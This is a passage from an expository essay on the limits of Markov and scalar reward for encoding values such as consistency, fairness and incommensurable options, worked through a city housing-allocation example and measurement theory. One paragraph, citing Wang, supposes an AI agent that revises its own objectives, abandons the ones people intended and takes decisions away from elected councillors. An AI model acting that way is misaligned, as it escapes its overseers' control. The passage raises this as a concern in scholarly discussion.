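| Consistent | Admit | Admit | a₁ + a₂ |
| Consistent | Refuse | Refuse | r₁ + r₂ |
| Inconsistent | Admit | Refuse | a₁ + r₂ |
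| Inconsistent | Refuse | Admit | r₁ + a₂ |

The returns of the two consistent policies add up to a₁ + a₂ + r₁ + r₂, and so do the returns of the two inconsistent ones. If both consistent policies ranked above both inconsistent ones, the first total would have to be larger than the second, so no choice of the four numbers can produce that ranking.

If a designer rewards each admission with 1 and each refusal with 0, admitting both is the best policy, with a return of 2. The inconsistent policies get 1 and refusing both gets 0. Training that stops early may therefore produce a policy that treats the two cases unequally, even where refusing both would have been acceptable. If the designer instead makes the consistent policies tie for first place, the inconsistent ones must tie with them, because the returns of the two consistent policies add up to the same total as those of the two inconsistent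 ones.

The same arithmetic applies to permissions. Suppose the city allows every combination of decisions except refusing both applicants. The rewards of 1 and 0 rank the three permitted policies above the forbidden one, but don't give all three the same return. If all three had the same return, the forbidden policy would have it too. A Markov reward for this rule therefore has to give some permitted policies higher returns than others, even though the rule permits them all equally.

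The officer's ranking breaks the fifth axiom. She prefers to admit the second applicant if the first was admitted, and to refuse the second if the first was refused. The earlier decision reverses her ranking of what follows, as the promise did.

Abel and colleagues also measured how common such failures are. They generated small environments, most with four states and three actions, drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each measurement, and checked whether each set had a suitable reward. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. The proportion that had one fell as the policies in a set differed more from each other, though Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose. Results from random sets are also weak evidence of how often the problem affects values that people hold. The principle about like cases is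 better evidence, because courts and public bodies already follow it.

Designers can check for these failures in advance with an efficient algorithm from Abel and colleagues. Given a finite environment and a set of acceptable policies, it either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies with policies that differ from one of them in a single action, then solves the resulting inequalities. However, it needs a full description of the environment and the acceptable policies, which a city seldom has. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

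### Adding the past to the state

The usual reply is that the two applicants' states were badly designed. If the second state also records what happened to the first applicant, the reward can be 1 for giving the same answer and 0 for a different one, which ranks both consistent policies above both inconsistent ones. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others showing that adding such information to the state resolves the original example. It can also resolve the promise case.

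The reply is correct, so the proof limits what rewards can express under a given description of the state but does not rule out every reward for consistency. However, the number of possible records of yes-or-no decisions doubles with each applicant, reaching 2¹⁹, or 524,288, before the twentieth. Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason to doubt that rewards based on unrestricted histories are a realistic target for learning.

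The city might need to store only the last decision for each type of applicant, so that the system could check whether the present decision matches it. Reward machines, one of the 17 ways of specifying objectives that Subramani and colleagues compare, work this way. They keep a small memory that changes as events occur, and the reward for an action depends on what is in that memory.

To keep the record short, however, someone must decide which applicants count as the same type. Two people with the same income and family size may differ because one uses a wheelchair, and whether that difference matters depends on the decision being made. The moral judgement is then part of the state description instead of the reward. The designer must also decide what happens if the first decision was a mistake, since a reward for matching it encourages the system to repeat the mistake.

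### Combining several values

The reward in the housing example combined task, equity, ethics and compliance with fixed weights. A designer might prefer another rule, such as putting the worst-off district first. Skalse and Abate's main theorem concerns such rules. Suppose there are k separate Markov rewards with the same discount factor, and some rule ranks policies by their expected returns on each. If any single Markov reward produces the same ranking in that environment, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does so too:

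R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

A more complex formula for the single reward would therefore achieve nothing that a weighted sum could not. A policy's expected return is calculated by multiplying the reward for each action in each state by how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions discounted, and adding the results. The return is therefore a linear function of these frequencies. If the ranking depends only on the k separate returns, two policies that agree on all of them must also have the same combined return. A linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of the separate returns, plus at most a constant. The economist John Harsanyi proved a related theorem in 1955 about combining the utilities of different people.

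Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four common rules and find that a single Markov reward can reproduce them only in special cases.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a single reward can reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | By compliance, then by task if compliance is tied | One value never affects the ranking, or both rank all policies in the same or exactly opposite order |
| Worst-off first | By the return of the district that does worst | The same district always does worst or ties for worst |
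| Thresholds | By how many values reach a set minimum | No policy changes whether any minimum is reached |
| Constrained | By task if compliance reaches a minimum, otherwise by compliance | Every policy reaches the minimum, none gets above it, or both values rank all policies alike |

The rule that puts the worst-off district first can't be written as a weighted sum of the districts' returns. Suppose one policy gives the north of the city a return of 10 and the south 0, and another does the reverse. A third policy chooses between north and south at random each time, which gives both an expected return of 5. The rule ranks the third policy highest because its worst-off district gets 5 instead of 0. Under any weighted sum, the third policy's total is halfway between the totals of the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

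The worst-off district's return is a single number that ranks the three policies, but it can't be split into rewards for separate steps. Whether an extra flat in the north improves the result depends on how both districts have done overall. Counting how many thresholds a policy meets also gives one number per policy, and Skalse and Abate supply such a number for the constrained rule. None of these rankings can be written as one Markov reward for each step.

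Lexical rankings are harder to represent. With a short list of policies, a large enough weight on the higher priority works. For example, if any two unequal compliance scores differ by at least 1, and task scores range from 0 to 10, a weight of 11 on compliance ensures that the task score never overrides it. But a policy that acts at random can have an average compliance only 0.001 lower than another's. The weight turns this into a difference of 0.011, which a small gain in task score outweighs. Larger weights fail for smaller differences, so no single weight works for all policies.

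Risk aversion causes a similar problem. A cautious city might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution by giving each additional unit of return less utility than the one before, which the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards can rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions alike only if one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A new reward that preserves the old ranking would therefore be no more cautious than the old reward. Exceptions exist in particular environments where many of those sequences are impossible, but a designer would need to know the environment in detail to use them.

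Researchers can still train systems on many of these goals. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for lexical, constrained and risk-averse learning. They also suggest a general method for any rule that changes smoothly with the separate returns, which is to estimate each return separately and then combine them. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 approaches and argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to train with current techniques. Reward machines and a logic for statements such as "this must always hold" each express some goals that the other cannot, so designers have to choose a method that suits the value they want to express.

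### Rules about what is possible

Some instructions concern what a system could do, as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which a system can follow without ever returning. They call such goals modal tasks, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

In the housing system, a modal rule might require that the city can always reverse a refusal. Whether it can depends on how the environment works. A city that keeps a rejected applicant's flat empty for a month can reverse the refusal during that time, but a city that lets the flat to someone else the same afternoon cannot.

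Skalse and Abate prove that for every modal task and every particular environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly. For the first city, the designer could list the states from which the city can reverse a refusal and penalise all the others. But that list would fail in the second city, and no single ordinary reward is correct in every environment unless the task's dependence on the environment makes no difference to the ranking.

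They think the result for a single environment is of little practical help, because people mostly use reinforcement learning in environments they can't fully describe in advance. This argument is persuasive for a system that moves from a simulation to a real city, but less so for one that stays in a small, well-understood setting. They propose that the system instead learn, alongside its main task, how much return it could achieve from each state, and that the reward depend on these estimates. They only sketch this method and leave testing to later work.

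### The dispute over whether scalar reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) claim that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They propose that a system maximising reward in a rich enough environment could develop perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities without a separate objective for each. One of their examples is a system that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect many, it might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

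Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but object to relying on a single number. Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues reply that a linear weighting can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on task and equity. If the weights add up to 1, one of the lopsided policies always gets at least 5, while the balanced policy gets 4. A defender of linear weighting could point out that tossing a coin between the lopsided policies gives an average of 5 on both objectives, which beats the balanced policy. But each toss still gives a lopsided result, which matters if the decision is made only once.

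The two groups also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case, and argue that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward would cover it. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors cover scalars but not the reverse. They are right about the mathematics, but vectors still need a rule for ranking them, as do the can-collecting robot's different combinations of cans and rescues. If that rule is a weighted sum, a scalar reward could have produced the same ranking.

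Vamplew and colleagues' biological evidence is weaker. They note that the brain values food more when an animal is hungry and water more when it is thirsty, and conclude that a single objective can't account for its behaviour. But a Markov reward can depend on the state, which can include hunger. Their practical arguments don't have this problem. A system that keeps its objectives separate can adapt quickly when people change their priorities, and can report which trade-off led to a bad decision. It can also recognise an unfamiliar trade-off and refer it to a person. Their example is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. They add that pursuing only pebbles could be dangerous, because nothing in that reward protects people who get in the way.

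The two sides of this dispute are largely addressing different questions. *Reward is enough*, by Silver and colleagues, is about what abilities a reward could produce, and a system might become highly intelligent by maximising a reward that represents nobody's values. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. The two papers are compatible, and Singh and Doina Precup co-wrote both.

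In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) recommend keeping the reward hypothesis but treating it with more caution. They propose abandoning two other habits of the field, its focus on environments over agents and its view of learning as a search that ends once the agent finds a solution. They advise designers to be aware that writing a goal as a Markov reward imposes five axioms on it, and to consider other ways of expressing goals. Their main example is completeness, which requires a ranking even between a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass.

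## Options that cannot be ranked

Anyone can compare Chang's stick with her billiard ball once they know whether to compare length or mass. Other comparisons stay difficult even when everyone agrees on what matters. The equality officer may know how many households each of two housing policies would help, and how fairly each would treat disabled applicants, and still conclude that neither policy is better. Anyone assigning rewards to the policies has to give one a higher number or give both the same number. Giving both the same number would be fine if "neither is better" meant the policies were equally good, but there is a well-known argument that it doesn't.

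### A missing unit and a missing ranking

Philosophers use the word "incommensurable" for two situations, which *Incommensurable Values* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes. In the first, one thing is better than another, but no scale measures how much better. For example, oatmeal may be a better breakfast than cereal without being better by any measurable amount. In the second, the two things can't be ranked, because neither is better and they aren't equally good. The entry uses the word only for the second situation, which violates completeness.

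Two values can lack a common unit without making any options incommensurable. In an example from Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), one shopper might be exactly as happy with three apples and four oranges as with one apple and seven oranges. Another might prefer neither bundle and yet not be indifferent between them. Apples and oranges differ in kind for both shoppers, so only their preferences can explain the difference. A choice between very different values can also be easy without a common unit, as in Wang's extreme example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

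### The small-improvement argument

Wang's main example of a hard choice comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, one of Sartre's students had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Suppose he had good estimates of how much he could contribute and how miserable she would be without him, and still found neither option better. This is the first premise of the small-improvement argument, which has two more premises and a conclusion.

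1. Joining is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Joining in a slightly more useful post is better than joining in the original post.
3. Joining in the more useful post is still not better than staying.
4. Joining and staying are therefore not equally good, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other.

Ordinary ties behave as step 4 requires. If two jars hold the same amount of money, adding a penny to one makes it the better jar to have. The second premise is hard to deny, since the new post differs from the old one only in being more useful. Most of the dispute is about the other two premises, which rely on the student's sense that he can't rank the options.

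The officer's case has the same structure. Two policies cost the same. The volume policy buys cheap flats without lifts and houses 100 households. The access policy buys step-free flats, houses 80 households and treats disabled applicants much more fairly. She judges that neither is better. Finding one more cheap flat would improve the volume policy, which would then house 101 households. If the original policies were equally good, this improvement would make the volume policy better than the access policy. She doesn't think it does, so the original policies were not equally good.

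No reward can match all her judgements. Let V, V⁺ and A be the reward numbers for the volume policy, the improved volume policy and the access policy. V⁺ must be higher than V, but if the reward ranked neither version above or below the access policy, V and V⁺ would both equal A and therefore each other. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz explains in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that a single number can't represent an option's place in such an ordering. Rabinowicz adds elsewhere that a list of numbers for each option might still do so.

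### Why the ranking is missing

In 1986, Joseph Raz applied the argument to careers in law and music and concluded that such options are incomparable. He also thought that some relationships depend on incomparability. Most people would take offence at an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month, and according to Raz, refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being a companion. He doesn't mean that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason.

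Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that some of these options are comparable after all. She thinks they stand in a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being on a par. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so is comparable with him. Chang thinks one small step can't make the difference between comparable and incomparable artists, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. A critic could object that reasoning by small steps also seems to show that a single grain of sand is a heap.

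In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, John Broome argues instead that some options cannot be ranked because "better than" can be vague. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after someone counts his hairs. "Redder than" seems to be vague in a similar way for some pairs of colours. If Broome is right about "better than", it is neither true nor false that the access policy is better. He gives two arguments for this view and considers neither conclusive.

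Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness. She objects in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that people can settle a vague question by decree, but not a hard comparison. If they agree to count the man as bald, nothing is left to find out. But if a teacher can't rank two very different finger paintings and simply declares Timmy's more beautiful than Tommy's, the question remains open. Defenders of vagueness had suggested that such lingering doubts come from high stakes, as in the choice of a career, but little depends on a finger painting. Chang's objection is also plausible for the housing policies, because residents could still sensibly ask whether the access policy was better after the council decreed that it was.

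Others think that a ranking exists but we don't know it. Wang replies that the student could predict every consequence correctly and still find the choice hard. But a defender of hidden rankings can say that the choice is hard because the student still doesn't know how much his mother's happiness matters compared with the war.

The explanations have different implications for a reward that always returns a verdict.

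| Explanation | How the two policies compare | What a reward does by ranking them |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | Neither is better and they are not equal | Reports a ranking that doesn't exist |
| Parity | They are on a par | Replaces parity with a different relation |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better, if either | Makes "better" more precise than it is, in one of several acceptable ways |
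| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Makes a guess that may be correct |

Scalar reward is therefore easier to defend if the difficulty in ranking the options comes from vagueness or ignorance. But the city could hope to discover the right ranking by learning more only if the problem is ignorance.

### Whether any weights are correct

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, and that people can't resolve some conflicts between them without sacrificing something important. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies this to AI and concludes that "there are no correct weights", which would mean that more research can't tell us how to weight these values.

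But some weights can still be wrong. Suppose the volume policy scores 4 for equity and the access policy scores 8. The weight is the number of extra households that would make up for losing one equity point. The access policy gains 4 points and loses 20 households, so the two policies tie at a weight of 5. A lower weight favours the volume policy and a higher one favours the access policy. The officer may think that choosing a weight of 1,000 would show contempt for homeless people, and that choosing zero would show contempt for disabled people, without believing that any single weight is correct.

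If she considers every rate from 3 to 8 reasonable, she can't rank the two policies. But she can rank the access policy above one that houses 85 households and scores 4 for equity, because it comes out ahead at every rate in that range. People can therefore weigh values sensibly without a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that having several values doesn't by itself make them incommensurable. Berlin's view is a weak objection to weighing values at all, though a good one to treating a single set of weights as the truth.

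### Arguments for completeness

Someone who leaves options unranked may be open to exploitation. Suppose the city runs the volume policy with 101 households and somebody offers to swap it for the access policy. Neither is better, so the city may accept. It may then accept a second offer, to swap the access policy for the volume policy with 100 households. If it accepts both, it ends up with a worse policy than it started with and would pay a small fee to switch back. Repeating the cycle would drain its budget, which is why philosophers call the argument a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* holds that arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence are compelling.

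Defenders of incommensurability have several answers. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that some options, such as a career and probably a housing policy, are worth choosing only if people stick with them. Broome argues that by choosing the access policy over the better version of the volume policy, the city has also chosen it over every worse version. It should therefore refuse the second swap unless it disowns its first choice. Chang thinks that people can commit themselves to one of two options on a par, and that the commitment gives them a new reason to stay with that option.

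A learning system can follow these answers only if its state records what the city gave up or committed to. A critic could also object that an option the city gave up last year should have no influence today. Even so, the money pump shows at most that swapping freely between unranked options is unwise, and it doesn't show which policy is better.

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) give a different argument that involves no series of trades. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incommensurable, and remain so when the artist's life is slightly improved. Suppose also that one coin toss decides the careers of two people.

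| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Anna is an artist, Ben a banker | Anna is a banker, Ben an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both have the improved artist's life | Both are bankers |

Each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but the artist's life is better in Lottery 2. Lottery 2 is therefore better for each of them and seems better overall. But the two people always have different careers in Lottery 1 and the same career in Lottery 2. If the careers are incommensurable, no outcome of either lottery seems better than any outcome of the other. It is also plausible that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than some outcome of the other, a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Negative Dominance. Lottery 2 would then not be better than Lottery 1, which contradicts the judgement that it is better overall.

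Tarsney and colleagues take this as evidence for completeness, but think that people who reject completeness should give up Negative Dominance. A calculation shows why giving it up is reasonable if incommensurability means that several complete rankings are acceptable. Suppose the artist's life is worth x, the banker's life y and the improvement 1, and we add up the values of the two lives. Lottery 1 gives x + y on either result. Lottery 2 gives 2x + 2 on heads and 2y on tails, which averages x + y + 1. Lottery 2 is better by 1 whatever x and y are, although x and y determine which of its outcomes beats those of Lottery 1. The calculation doesn't help people who think that no complete ranking is acceptable, so the argument is a more serious problem for them.

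### Why optimisation misses hard choices

Wang argues that current AI agents can't tell incommensurable options from equally good ones, and calls this the identification problem. Wang's main example is a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers across the United States gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but longer journeys cost more and increase the risk of damage to the organ. The researchers used historical transplant records to simulate hundreds of allocation rules. One rule ranked every candidate in the country by medical urgency, minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital.

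That rule gives each patient a single number, so it always produces a ranking and never shows that a choice is hard. Whoever sets the distance penalty makes the trade-off in advance. A weighted sum of households and equity works the same way. At a rate of 5, the volume and access policies both total 120, so the officer's hard choice becomes a tie, and one more cheap flat breaks it by raising the volume policy to 121.

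To compare whole rules, Bertsimas and colleagues recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, the distance livers travelled and how ill the recipients were. They then plotted the Pareto front, which consists of the rules that no other rule beats on one measure without doing worse on another. They left the choice among those rules to policymakers.

But the front doesn't show how the remaining rules compare. Two of them might be equally good or incommensurable, or one might be clearly better because it prevents many deaths and adds only a few miles. In Wang's fruit example, the two bundles are on the front for both shoppers, although one shopper is indifferent between them and the other finds them incommensurable.

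An agent's hesitation is also a poor test of whether options can be ranked. If it chooses each option half the time, the options may be equally good, or the agent may lack information. Chatbots can describe a choice as hard, but Wang doubts that they are weighing the options for themselves when they do.

Wang imagines ethics experts who all agree, with certainty, that several sets of weights are acceptable. An agent trained on one set would still rank options that the experts consider incommensurable. Wang concedes that older computer programs have the same limitation and that people have used them without complaint. The problem becomes more serious when a system makes a wider range of decisions with less supervision.

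### What forced choices erase

Raters who compare pairs of answers usually have to choose one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that such raters can't report that two answers are incomparable. If such a pair comes up again, a rater may choose the other answer. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rater in this position will look less than fully rational to the system learning from her, even though she has made no mistake.

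The Bradley-Terry model from the first section shows how her answer of "neither" is lost. Suppose the officer compares three options in pairs, the two versions of the volume policy and the access policy, and sees each pair equally often. She chooses the access policy half the time against either version. She chooses the version with 101 households over the version with 100 in only 88 per cent of comparisons, because she sometimes misreads the figures. The model must fit all these choices using one score for each option.

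| Comparison | Officer | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|
| 101 households over 100 | 88% | 75% |
| 101 households over the access policy | 50% | 63% |
| Access policy over 100 households | 50% | 63% |

The model places the access policy halfway between the two versions of the volume policy. It turns both hard choices into mild preferences and weakens her only real preference. More comparisons with the same percentages would not change this.

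A single choice is even less informative. Wang notes that someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and come to prefer it after further thought. A button marked "incommensurable" might help, but Wang doubts that many raters could distinguish incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones. Designers could instead slightly improve one option and repeat the comparison. If the options were tied, the rater should now prefer the improved one. If she doesn't, she may find the options incommensurable or just be unsure about the facts.

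### Rankings with gaps

Mathematicians and economists have worked out how to represent preferences that leave some options unranked. Abel and colleagues mention that Robert Aumann criticised completeness in 1962 because it demands so much of the person who holds the preferences. Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, a utility function can respect every preference that a person does have. But the function also ranks the options that she left unranked. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok avoided this by using a set of utility functions. They proved that if preferences satisfy versions of the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a set for which

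X is at least as good as Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's under every utility function in the set.

X is better than Y if every function gives X at least as high a value as Y and at least one gives it a higher value. The options are equally good if every function gives them the same value, and incommensurable if two functions rank them in opposite ways. For the officer, each reasonable exchange rate gives one function. If the same policy has the higher value at both the lowest and highest rates, it also does at every rate between them, so only those two rates need checking.

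| Policy | Households | Equity | Total at a rate of 3 | Total at a rate of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 100 | 4 | 112 | 132 |
| Volume, one more flat | 101 | 4 | 113 | 133 |
| Volume, twenty more flats | 120 | 4 | 132 | 152 |
| Access | 80 | 8 | 104 | 144 |

The two rates give opposite rankings of the access policy and the original volume policy, and adding one flat to the volume policy doesn't change that. Adding twenty makes it better than the access policy at both rates. Using two rates therefore reproduces all the officer's judgements, which no single number per policy could do.

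A weighted sum uses only one rate, so it ranks all the options. Ranking by Pareto improvement places one option above another only if it does better at every possible rate, including rates the officer considers absurd, so it leaves too many pairs unranked. Using a set of reasonable rates falls between these extremes. Designers can apply any of the three methods to a vector reward for households and equity.

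Wang suggests building the set into an AI agent as an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights. The agent would treat an option as better only if all the models agreed. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury in which each member has a different but permissible ranking. Wang leaves engineers to find out whether the design is practical, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. If it works, the obstacle to identifying hard choices is the use of only one reward model rather than optimisation itself, since every model in the ensemble is an ordinary reward model. Somebody still has to choose the range of weights, and it would be difficult to explain why a rate of 8 is reasonable but 8.1 is not.

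### Choosing without calling one option better

The city has to adopt one of the policies even if neither is better. Spizzirri raises this problem for methods that keep a Pareto front. To act, the system must use some weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking a person every time isn't practical on a large scale. Leaving the options unranked may therefore seem pointless.

But the city can choose an option without claiming that it was better. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished optimising, or choosing an option at least as good as every alternative, from maximising, or choosing one that is not worse than any alternative. A council that adopts the access policy maximises in Sen's sense, and can record that neither policy was better. Chang would object that a justified choice requires some positive relation between the options, but she thinks parity is one.

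The council's record of its choice affects later decisions. Suppose the council adopts the access policy and the designers turn this choice into a reward with a rate of 8. The access policy's total is then 12 higher than the volume policy's. If the city later finds 11 more cheap flats, a system trained on this reward will still choose the access policy, even though the council never decided that 11 more households were too few to change its mind. If the record instead shows only that the council chose between unranked policies, the system has a reason to ask the council again.

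Chang has argued that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a person. Wang replies that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice to its driver, and that doing so could be dangerous. But housing policies change slowly enough for the council to decide. Wang thinks tossing a coin is fine for a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, but often inappropriate for one as serious as the student's.

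An AI system could also try to resolve the choice itself. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning any new facts. If the student decided this way to join the fight, he would have changed his priorities and, to some extent, himself. Wang knows of no technology that lets AI agents revise their objectives as people do. Some systems adjust their own reward models, but they do so through learning procedures that people designed for human purposes. Wang calls this the resolution problem and is unsure whether anyone should try to solve it, because an agent that could revise its objectives might abandon the ones people wanted it to have. In the housing case, it would also take a decision about fairness away from councillors, whom residents can vote out.

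## What the numbers on a scoring form measure

When the officer weighed households against equity, she was unsure of the exchange rate but didn't question the equity scores. She scored one policy 4 and the other 8, and every rate she considered treated the difference as exactly 4 points. People use numbers on forms for purposes as different as counting vacant flats and recording mild unease, and the same arithmetic isn't always valid.

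### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how we can change their numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. For example, a hardness scale gives harder minerals higher numbers, and any other rising series would work as well. On an interval scale, the relative sizes of the gaps also matter, so we can only multiply all the numbers by the same positive amount and add a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as mass, also has a true zero, so we can multiply all the numbers by the same positive amount but not add a constant.

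*Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) uses these permitted changes as a test. A statement is meaningful if no permitted change to its scales alters whether it is true. "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" fails, because 80°F is twice 40°F, but the same temperatures in Celsius are about 26.7 and 4.4. A meaningful statement can still be false. *Measurement of Pollution* (Roberts, 2009) gives the example of someone who claims to weigh 1,000 times as much as the Statue of Liberty, which is false in every unit.

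Averages often fail the test. In another of Roberts's examples, experts rate the loudness of machines from 1 (quiet) to 5 (extremely loud). One group of machines gets 5, 3 and 1, an average of 3, and another gets 4, 4 and 2, an average of 3.33. If the labels from 1 to 5 become 30, 40, 65, 75 and 100, the order stays the same, but the first group now averages 65 and the second 63.33. The second group has the higher median, or middle score, under both sets of labels. Roberts grants that the raters may have meant the labels to be equally spaced, in which case the scale was more than ordinal.

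### Relabelling the unlawful option

In the housing example, the unlawful option A scored 2 for compliance and the lawful option B scored 9. Suppose the city's lawyers are confident only in the order of these scores. No option scored 0 or 1, so the city can change the 2 to a 0 without changing the order. A's total then falls from 6.6 to 6.2, while B's stays at 6.4. Training now favours the lawful option, although the flats and the law are the same as before.

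A leads by 4 task points, which are worth 1.6 at a weight of 0.4. Compliance has a weight of 0.2, so B needs a compliance lead of more than 8 points to win. B's lead was 7 under the original labels and is 9 under the new ones, so A wins with the original labels and B wins with the new ones. If the labels are ordinal, the form contains no information about which lead is correct.

Sarkar's rubric for financial advice has the same weakness. An answer with one Yes and one No scores 1.3, and an answer with two Partials scores 1.2. If Partial were worth 0.7 instead of 0.6, the second answer would score higher, 1.4 to 1.3.

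For the scores to form an interval scale, raters would have to judge the size of the gaps between allocations as well as their order. The officer would have to think that moving an allocation from 2 to 4 is as large an improvement as moving it from 7 to 9, and her judgements about different gaps would have to be consistent with each other. The city could check this with von Neumann and Morgenstern's break-even gambles. For example, if a 5 is placed correctly, she should find an allocation scored 5 exactly as good as an even chance of one scored 2 or one scored 8. She would have to answer such questions for every label on every form.

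Designers can also train on the order alone. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) take one clip of behaviour from each rating class, such as bad, neutral and good, and train a reward model to put the clips in that order. An earlier method pushed the returns of all the clips in a class towards the middle of a preset band, which could exclude the rater's true reward. The new method avoids this. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the raters make no mistakes, it accepts every available reward function that keeps the classes in order, and no others. Because the ratings give only an order, rewards with very different gaps between the classes can fit them equally well. A designer who adds such a reward to a task score still has to get the size of those gaps from another source.

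### Weights and ranges

Even on a perfect interval scale, a weight's meaning depends on the size of a point. If the city marks compliance out of 100 instead of 10 and keeps the weight at 0.2, compliance counts ten times as much as before. Weights of 0.4 for task and 0.2 for compliance mean only that one task point makes up for two compliance points. The claim that task matters twice as much as compliance has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how much each point represents.

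A criterion's influence also depends on the range of its scores, as Welsch points out for environmental data in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*. In the housing example, equity has a weight of 0.2 but does not affect the choice between A and B, because both score 6 on it.

Designers often rescale the scores on each criterion so that the worst option on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1. With only A and B on the list, A gets 1 for task and 0 for compliance, B gets the reverse, and A wins 0.4 to 0.2. If an option D joins the list, scoring 0 for task, 5 for compliance and the same as the others for equity and ethics, it widens the range of task scores. B's task score then rises from 0 to 0.56 and its total to 0.42, so B beats A because of an option nobody would choose. Welsch warns that new observations can shift such endpoints and recommends against using them to compare situations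 over time. Fixed endpoints avoid the problem, but somebody has to pick them, and Welsch considers any choice partly arbitrary.

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options with several objectives, set weights using a procedure called swing weighting. The council first imagines an allocation with the worst available score on everything, then decides which score it would most like to raise from worst to best. For A and B, it could raise task from 5 to 9 or compliance from 2 to 9. Suppose it picks compliance, gives that swing 100 points, and judges the task swing to be worth 60. Dividing both by 160 gives the stretched scores weights of 0.625 for compliance and 0.375 for task, and B then has the higher total.

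The city's original weights valued the task swing at 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and the compliance swing at 7 × 0.2 = 1.4, whereas the council valued the compliance swing more. The designer could easily have missed this, because people can say how important compliance is without comparing swings. If the ranges change, the council has to answer the questions again. Swing weighting also assumes that the considerations, once measured, can be added together, and whether they can is a separate question.

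### Which averages survive a change of units

Welsch uses Dutch pollution figures to show that the choice of unit can reverse a trend. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The plain average of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255, so pollution seemed to have declined. But phosphorus can also be expressed as the amount of nitrogen that would do the same damage, which is ten times as large. With that unit, the average rose from 1,635 to 1,650.

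The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. It multiplies the scores instead of adding them, with each weight as a power:

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₖ^wₖ

Multiplying one score by ten for every option changes all the results by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. With equal weights, the Dutch figures fall whichever way phosphorus is measured.

Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which rankings stay the same under which changes of scale. They assumed, among other things, that small changes in the scores don't abruptly change the ranking and that improving any of an option's scores counts in its favour.

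| What may change while the weights stay fixed | Ranking that survives |
|---|---|
| The unit and zero of each score, separately | At best, one that follows a single score and ignores the rest |
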